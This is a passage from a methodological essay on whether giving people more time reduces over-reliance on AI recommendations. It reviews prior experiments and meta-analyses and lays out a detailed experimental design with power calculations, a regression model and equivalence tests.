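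In a two-option task, people do worse than the AI only if they lose more by rejecting its right answers than they gain by rejecting its wrong ones. The hotel-review result therefore means that disagreement did more harm than good. It doesn't follow that people should disagree less, because they would also do better if they disagreed just as often but in the right cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at the task may also be better at judging when to trust it.

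The pattern has continued with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

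Both analyses average over very different tasks, and neither measures over-reliance directly. People can follow most of an AI's wrong answers and still lose more accuracy by rejecting its right ones, as they did in the face-matching task. People are also not always reluctant to take advice from machines. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. But someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still give it less weight than its accuracy deserves.

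On the student task in Experiment 2, people alone and the AI alone were about equally accurate, so neither trusting nor doubting the AI could make much difference to overall accuracy. A remedy that increases disagreement is more likely to harm an organisation that uses an AI because the AI outperforms its staff.

### Deception, lay participants and low stakes

The false claim about accuracy affects both how to interpret the student-task result and how far it generalizes. Collins (2026) points out in *The AI behind the curtain* that experimental economists have a strong norm against lying to participants, while researchers in human-computer interaction do not. One reason for the norm is that suspicion changes behaviour. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants who suspected a deception were less likely to go along with the group.

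Many Mechanical Turk workers take part in many studies, and Collins worries that earlier deceptions have taught them to doubt what researchers say. If some participants in the student task did not believe the 85% figure, they would have needed less evidence to overrule the AI. Nobody knows what accuracy they assumed, so nobody can calculate how often an unbiased person in their position should have disagreed.

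The researchers defend the false figure on the grounds that an AI's accuracy can also fall in real use. Collins answers that the figure still makes the experiment harder to interpret, because participants' trust was justified. The defence is reasonable if the question is what happens when an AI gets worse and nobody notices. People would then trust the AI too much, and their employer would want to know whether more time to decide helps.

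Correct information might help people more than extra time. In the Bayesian example, a person with 10 seconds who believes the 85% figure rejects 48% of wrong predictions. If they knew the true figure was 58.3%, they would reject 77%, a larger improvement than 15 extra seconds would give. Their overall accuracy would rise from 77% to 82%, the same as they would achieve alone (own calculation), so in this example the AI makes the person less accurate only because of the false claim.

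Experiments can be honest with participants, as when Dietvorst and colleagues told them the model's real average error. But true statements can still mislead people. Logg and colleagues described the average of earlier participants' estimates as the output of an algorithm, which Collins considers technically true but likely to make people imagine something more sophisticated.

#### Participants without expertise

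Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not experts in assessing students, but say that they trained everyone first and, in Experiment 2, gave people information that the AI lacked. People and the AI were each about 60% accurate in that experiment, which Rastogi and colleagues take as a sign that these measures worked. This is weak evidence, because they had weakened the AI by removing its second, third and fourth most important items of information. People who could see all ten items still got only 62% right, when random guessing would get 50%.

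They also argue that studying experts is expensive, that lay people can stand in for them when the aim is to understand general patterns of behaviour, and that experts making critical decisions use mental shortcuts too. The last point makes it plausible that experts sometimes over-rely on AI, but it doesn't show that extra time would affect them in the same way. Experts may gain little from a longer wait because they need only a few seconds to see what matters in a record, or they may gain more than beginners because their knowledge takes time to apply.

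Evidence on whether crowdworkers respond differently to AI is mixed. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). Vaccaro and colleagues caution, however, that such comparisons can reflect other differences between the experiments.

#### Decisions without consequences

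Participants' answers did not affect any student. Rastogi and colleagues say they reduced this problem by paying a bonus for accuracy, but in Experiment 1 the bonus came to less than three cents per test case (own calculation), which is a poor substitute for being responsible for a loan decision or a diagnosis.

Larger rewards do not necessarily change how people use advice. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to earn $120 for accurate assessments, and found that the offer made no significant difference to the AI's effect. Serious subject matter may not change how people use advice either. In a study reported by Lab Manager, random advice from robots swayed people who knew it could be wrong. Colin Holbrook, one of the study's principal investigators, calls for "healthy skepticism" about AI, especially in life-or-death decisions.

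Higher stakes could also change the effect of enforced time. Someone paid a few dollars for half an hour of online work has little reason to read a record closely, so a forced wait may get them to read something they would have skipped. A loan officer who has to answer for a bad decision may already read the whole file, and would then spend any extra seconds waiting.

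## How to run a test that could answer the question

No experiment so far has compared people working at their own pace with people who had to take longer while also using an AI's natural errors and a no-advice baseline. The procedure below does all three. Its steps follow the order in which researchers have to make their choices, because each choice limits the next. The running example is a two-option task, like the student task, with an AI that is right on 80% of cases.

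### 1. State the claim

A testable claim specifies the kind of extra time, the comparison and the outcome. An example is "People who must spend at least 40 seconds with a case and the AI's recommendation will reject more of the AI's natural errors than people who can answer whenever they like." Replacing "whenever they like" with "within 10 seconds" would turn this into a claim about the harm of rushing. Showing the recommendation only for the last 10 seconds would make it a claim about delayed advice. An employer who already lets staff work at their own pace needs evidence on the original claim.

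The researchers should also name disagreement with correct advice and overall accuracy as outcomes, because a single reliance rate can combine reliance on right and wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow an AI more often without a matching change in accuracy. A breakdown of the cases showed that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

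Like the hotel-review study, answer-first experiments such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) often measure the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice and the share of right first answers that they keep after wrong advice. These measures can mislead in a study of time because more people start with the right answer when they have longer to look. Each measure then covers different people and cases in the two time conditions.

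### 2. Cross time with advice

The basic design has four groups. Two work at their own pace and two have enforced time, and in each pair one group sees the AI's recommendations and the other works alone. All four draw cases from the same pool, so the researchers can check how well people working alone do on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Let d_wrong be the share of the AI's errors that people reject when they see its advice, and let b_wrong be the share of the same cases that people get right alone. The pull of wrong advice is then:

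pull = b_wrong − d_wrong

Suppose that extra time raises d_wrong from 40% to 50%. If b_wrong rises from 60% to 70%, the pull stays at 20 points, and people have only become better at the task. If b_wrong stays at 60%, the pull has halved to 10 points (own calculation, invented figures). The same subtraction on cases where the AI is right shows whether people have lost some of the benefit of good advice.

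### 3. Choose the times and record how people use them

The enforced period has to be longer than most people would choose. If it equals the median time in a pilot, half of the answers would have taken at least that long anyway. A 15-point benefit for the other half would then average 7.5 points overall, and detecting it would take about four times as many people (own calculation). Setting the period so that 90% of pilot answers are faster avoids most of this dilution. In the running example, people typically take 15 seconds and the enforced period is 40. A third pair of groups with a 10-second deadline would link the results to the older experiments, but it isn't needed to test the main claim.

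A time limit has no effect if nobody reaches it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people estimated probabilities before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, with 60 seconds for each round. The median final answer came after 7 seconds, and people reached the limit in only about 0.11% of rounds, so doubling it would have changed almost nothing.

The researchers should therefore log how people spend the wait, including when they leave the experiment's window. For its fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) recorded the time people spent on each statement, whether they clicked a search link, and whether they said they had used an outside source. Such records can help explain a null result, for example if people spent most of the wait in another window.

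The main analysis should use the time people were assigned, not the time they chose to take. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used the time people spent on their second decision to help predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. That is reasonable for exploring data, but people may take longer because a case is hard or because they already doubt the AI.

Researchers also should not drop people who ignored the time rule, because doing so can greatly distort the result. In *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017), people in 21 laboratories decided how much money to contribute to a group, either within 10 seconds or after waiting at least 10. In the hurried group, 65.9% missed the limit. When the analysis included everyone, hurried people contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others. When it included only those who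 kept to the rule, hurried people contributed 10.37 points more, probably because the slow people had been dropped from the hurried group alone.

Software can enforce a minimum wait by locking the answer button. If the researchers add a deadline group, they should count its timeouts separately.

### 4. Choose the cases and tell people the truth

The test should use errors the AI actually made, because staff would have to catch errors like these. If the AI rarely errs, the researchers can raise the proportion of cases it got wrong, as long as they tell participants how accurate it is on the test cases. A separate set of planted errors can show whether extra time helps people catch only those.

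Each person should see a random selection of test cases from a large pool. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) argues that a replication needs new cases as well as new people, and often more cases than the original. The student data would have allowed this. About 313 records were left for testing, and the AI in Experiment 1 was wrong on a third of them, which gives roughly 105 natural errors to draw from (own calculation).

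Whether a decision counts as a mistake depends on what the person knows about the AI. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can attribute mistakes to bias only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best answer from the information provided. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flawed human behaviour, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

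They give the example of an experiment on booking flights. Participants know that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. If delays are rare, most of the AI's warnings could be false alarms even at that accuracy, so nobody can say how often a sensible person would follow them. In the running example, participants need to know:

- how often students pass
- how often the AI is right when it predicts a pass, and when it predicts a fail
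- how much they earn for a right answer and lose for a wrong one

Researchers should pay participants for the same outcome they measure. If they measure accuracy but pay more for catching failures, some apparent errors will be sensible responses to the pay.

Participants may not believe the accuracy figure, so researchers should ask how accurate they expect the AI to be. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, people who expected the AI to be more accurate were more likely to switch to its guess. Most participants stated their expectations at the end, when their earlier choices could have influenced their answers. The experimenters therefore added conditions in which people estimated the AI's accuracy before seeing any of its guesses, with money depending on their answers.

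Asking for a probability as well as "pass" or "fail" would show when people adjust their judgement without switching their answer. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying for these estimates with a proper scoring rule, under which people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

### 5. Choose between separate groups and repeated conditions

Testing each person under every time condition requires fewer people, but hurried or careful habits can carry over from one condition to the next. Separate groups are better for testing time because the claim is about a lasting workplace rule. If separate groups are too expensive, the researchers can follow Agarwal and colleagues, who gave everyone five versions of AI assistance in random order. Carry-over could not affect comparisons between people that used only the first version each person received.

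Advice is easier to vary within a person, who can judge one block of cases alone and another with the AI. This requires fewer participants, but each must judge twice as many cases, and long sessions cause other problems. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023), 47 people each judged 50 short biographies, and one in every five recommendations was wrong. In three of the four conditions, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 points per set of five biographies, or 13 points from the first set to the last. People who judged all 50 in one session without explanations sped up from about 24 seconds per case to about 10 (own calculations from the fitted lines).

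A group working at its own pace may therefore be much faster by the end of the experiment than you would expect from a short pilot. The pilot should be as long as the experiment, and the order of cases should be random.

The bonus for each right answer should be the same in every group, because changing the incentives was enough to reduce over-reliance in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people. Even with equal bonuses, people working at their own pace can finish early and earn more per hour. An unrelated task that fills the rest of the session would remove that reward for rushing.

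People may also quit because they dislike waiting, which would leave the enforced-time group with unusually patient participants. Telling people how long the study could take before assigning them to groups would reduce this risk. The researchers should also report how many people quit in each group.

### 6. Fix the sample size

Suppose that the smallest effect of interest is a rise of 7.5 percentage points in the rejection of wrong advice, from 46.25% to 53.75%. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent answers in each condition is:

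n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives about 700 answers per group. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the researchers multiply this number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In this formula, m is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. With 10 wrong recommendations and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group needs about 1,950 answers, or 195 people (own calculation).

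The correlation is a guess until a pilot estimates it. At 0.1, the test needs about 130 people per group, and at 0.4 it needs about 320. More cases per person are a poor substitute for more people, as *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) also concludes. Showing each person 20 wrong recommendations instead of 10 would lower the number needed per group only from 195 to about 167 (own calculation).

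These figures ignore differences between cases. Because cases differ, power also depends on how many different errors are in the pool. The table shows the power of a test with 195 people per group when each person sees 10 errors from the pool (own calculation, with invented figures for the variation).

| Different AI errors in the pool | Power if the effect of time varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points | Power if the standard deviation is 20 points |
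|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 19% |
| 40 | 67% | 44% |
| 100 | 75% | 61% |

With 10 errors and the larger variation, power would be at most 22% even with unlimited participants (own calculation).

Testing whether the pull of advice changes takes even more people, because the test compares two differences. To detect a 7.5-point change, each of the four groups needs about 390 people, or 1,560 in all. If half the people spend 15 seconds on each case and the other half spend 40 seconds, 50 cases per person would take about 600 hours in total. At the £9 an hour that Kokje and colleagues paid, that would cost about £5,400 before training and fees (own calculation).

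A change in overall accuracy is harder to detect. If the AI is right 80% of the time and people reject 7.5 percentage points more of its errors, accuracy rises by only 1.5 points. Detecting that gain would take about 1,100 people per group, assuming that people reject 10% of correct advice with either amount of time (own calculation). A smaller study can estimate accuracy, but it should not be presented as able to settle whether more time improves it.

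### 7. Register the analysis

The pre-registration should contain the model itself. Let P be the probability that a person's answer differs from the AI's, whether or not the person saw the AI's. T is 1 for enforced time and 0 for own pace, and S is 1 if the person saw the advice and 0 if not. For the cases where the AI was wrong, the model is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + bT + cS + e(T × S) + u_person + v_case + w_case T + x_case S + z_case(T × S)

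The term b is the effect of extra time on people working alone, and b + e is its effect on people with advice. A positive e means that extra time reduced the influence of wrong advice. The terms u and v have the same role as in the mixed-effects model for the student task, and the last three terms allow the effects of time and advice to vary from case to case. The researchers fit the same model to the cases where the AI was right, where a positive e means that extra time reduced the influence of correct advice.

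The researchers also have to state in the plan whether the conclusion rests on odds or percentage points, because the two can give different results. If time raises b_wrong from 70% to 80%, it multiplies the odds by 1.7. The same multiplier would raise d_wrong from 40% to 53%. The model would show no interaction (e = 0), although the pull fell from 30 points to 27 (own calculation). Percentage points are easier to convert into gains and losses, so the researchers should express the model's predictions in points and base the main test on those.

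Exclusion rules should not depend on the outcome. Kokje and colleagues checked attention with photographs of a man and a woman, which the AI labelled as the same person, and excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. This rule removes people who are not looking, but also those who follow the AI most blindly. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by showing no AI answer on their attention checks. Kokje and colleagues also excluded people who scored below 50%. In a study of time, that rule could remove more people from the group given less time and so understate the harm of haste.

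Before collecting data, the researchers should run the whole analysis on simulated participants, as Hullman and colleagues advise. One simulation should contain no effect, another the smallest effect of interest, and a third a general rise in wariness. If the analysis can't distinguish these three cases, the researchers should change the design.

### 8. Decide what would count as no useful effect

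A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that extra time is useless. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) crossed AI advice with higher stakes. Stakes did not significantly change the effect of advice on accuracy (p = 0.576), but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −4 to 7 percentage points (own calculation), which includes effects large enough to matter to many employers.

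The researchers first choose the smallest effect worth having, so that a null result is informative. If t is the extra time per case and G is the gain in accuracy, each additional correct decision takes t / G of extra time. In the running example, 25 extra seconds for a gain of 1.5 points comes to about 28 minutes (own calculation). Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision does.

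An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects at least that large. Lakens (2017) describes the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. Such effects are ruled out if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits, here −7.5 and 7.5 points. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends setting the limits in raw units such as these and calling a result inconclusive when it rules out neither zero nor the smallest effect of interest.

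With 195 people per group, the 90% interval extends about 4.4 points on either side of the estimate. If time has no effect, the study has a 75% chance of showing equivalence, and about 213 people per group would raise that to 80%. If the true effect is 3 points, which is real but too small to matter, the chance with 195 people per group falls to about 50% (own calculation, ignoring variation between cases).

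Showing that an effect is large enough to matter is also harder than showing that it isn't zero. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, require the whole 95% interval to lie beyond the smallest effect of interest. With 195 people per group, the estimate would have to exceed about 12.7 points, and the study would have an 80% chance of exceeding that only if the true effect were 15 points (own calculation).

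### A registered trial with a fixed time limit

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered in August 2026, has several of these features. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky plan to have 400 people count objects in images, in three modules of 30 tasks. Participants get AI recommendations in only one of the first two modules, chosen at random, and can bid for access to the AI in the third. They earn 25 cents for each right answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one, depending on their group.

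Despite the title, the experiment can't show whether more time reduces over-reliance, because everyone has the same fixed time for each task. It can show whether access to an AI changes how many tasks people attempt and how many they get right under a time limit, and whether people pay more for the AI when the penalty for errors is larger. Chupak and colleagues calculate that they can detect a 1.9-point difference in accuracy between working with and without the AI. A difference between two penalty groups in how much the AI helps would have to be about 4.7 points to be detected (own calculation).

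The design would need only one major change to test time, which is to assign half of the 400 people to a longer period. That would give 200 people per group, just above the 195 in the worked example. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so a module of 30 tasks contains about 10 wrong recommendations. One complication is that people choose whether to reveal each recommendation, and those who don't look can't reject it. It would help that the software records separately whether people reveal a recommendation and whether they copy it into their answer. Another complication is that people who reject a wrong count can give a different wrong count.

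The experiment was scheduled to run from 30 September to 7 October 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 15 September, lists no results, and none appear to have come out by early December.

### What each pattern of results would mean

The table applies to tests that compare enforced time with letting people decide at their own pace. "No real change" means that the equivalence test ruled out a change large enough to matter, which is a stronger finding than a non-significant difference.

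| Rejection of wrong advice | Rejection of right advice | Accuracy of people working alone | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No real change | No real change | Extra time reduces over-reliance, and better performance at the task does not explain it. |
| Rises | Rises by the same number of points | No real change | People have become warier of all advice. Accuracy improves only if the AI is right less than half the time. |
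| Rises | Falls or does not change | Rises by the same amount on the same cases | Extra time helps people judge the cases. The wait may be worthwhile, but the pull of the advice has not changed. |
| No real change | No real change | Rises | People could do better with more time, but those with the AI do not benefit. The pull of wrong advice has grown. |
| Falls | Falls | No real change | People defer to the AI more when they have longer. Over-reliance rises, though accuracy may improve if the AI is good. |
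| No real change | No real change | No real change | Waiting is not worth the time for these people, cases and AI. |
| The interval includes both zero and a worthwhile effect | Any | Any | The test is inconclusive and needs more people, more cases or both. |
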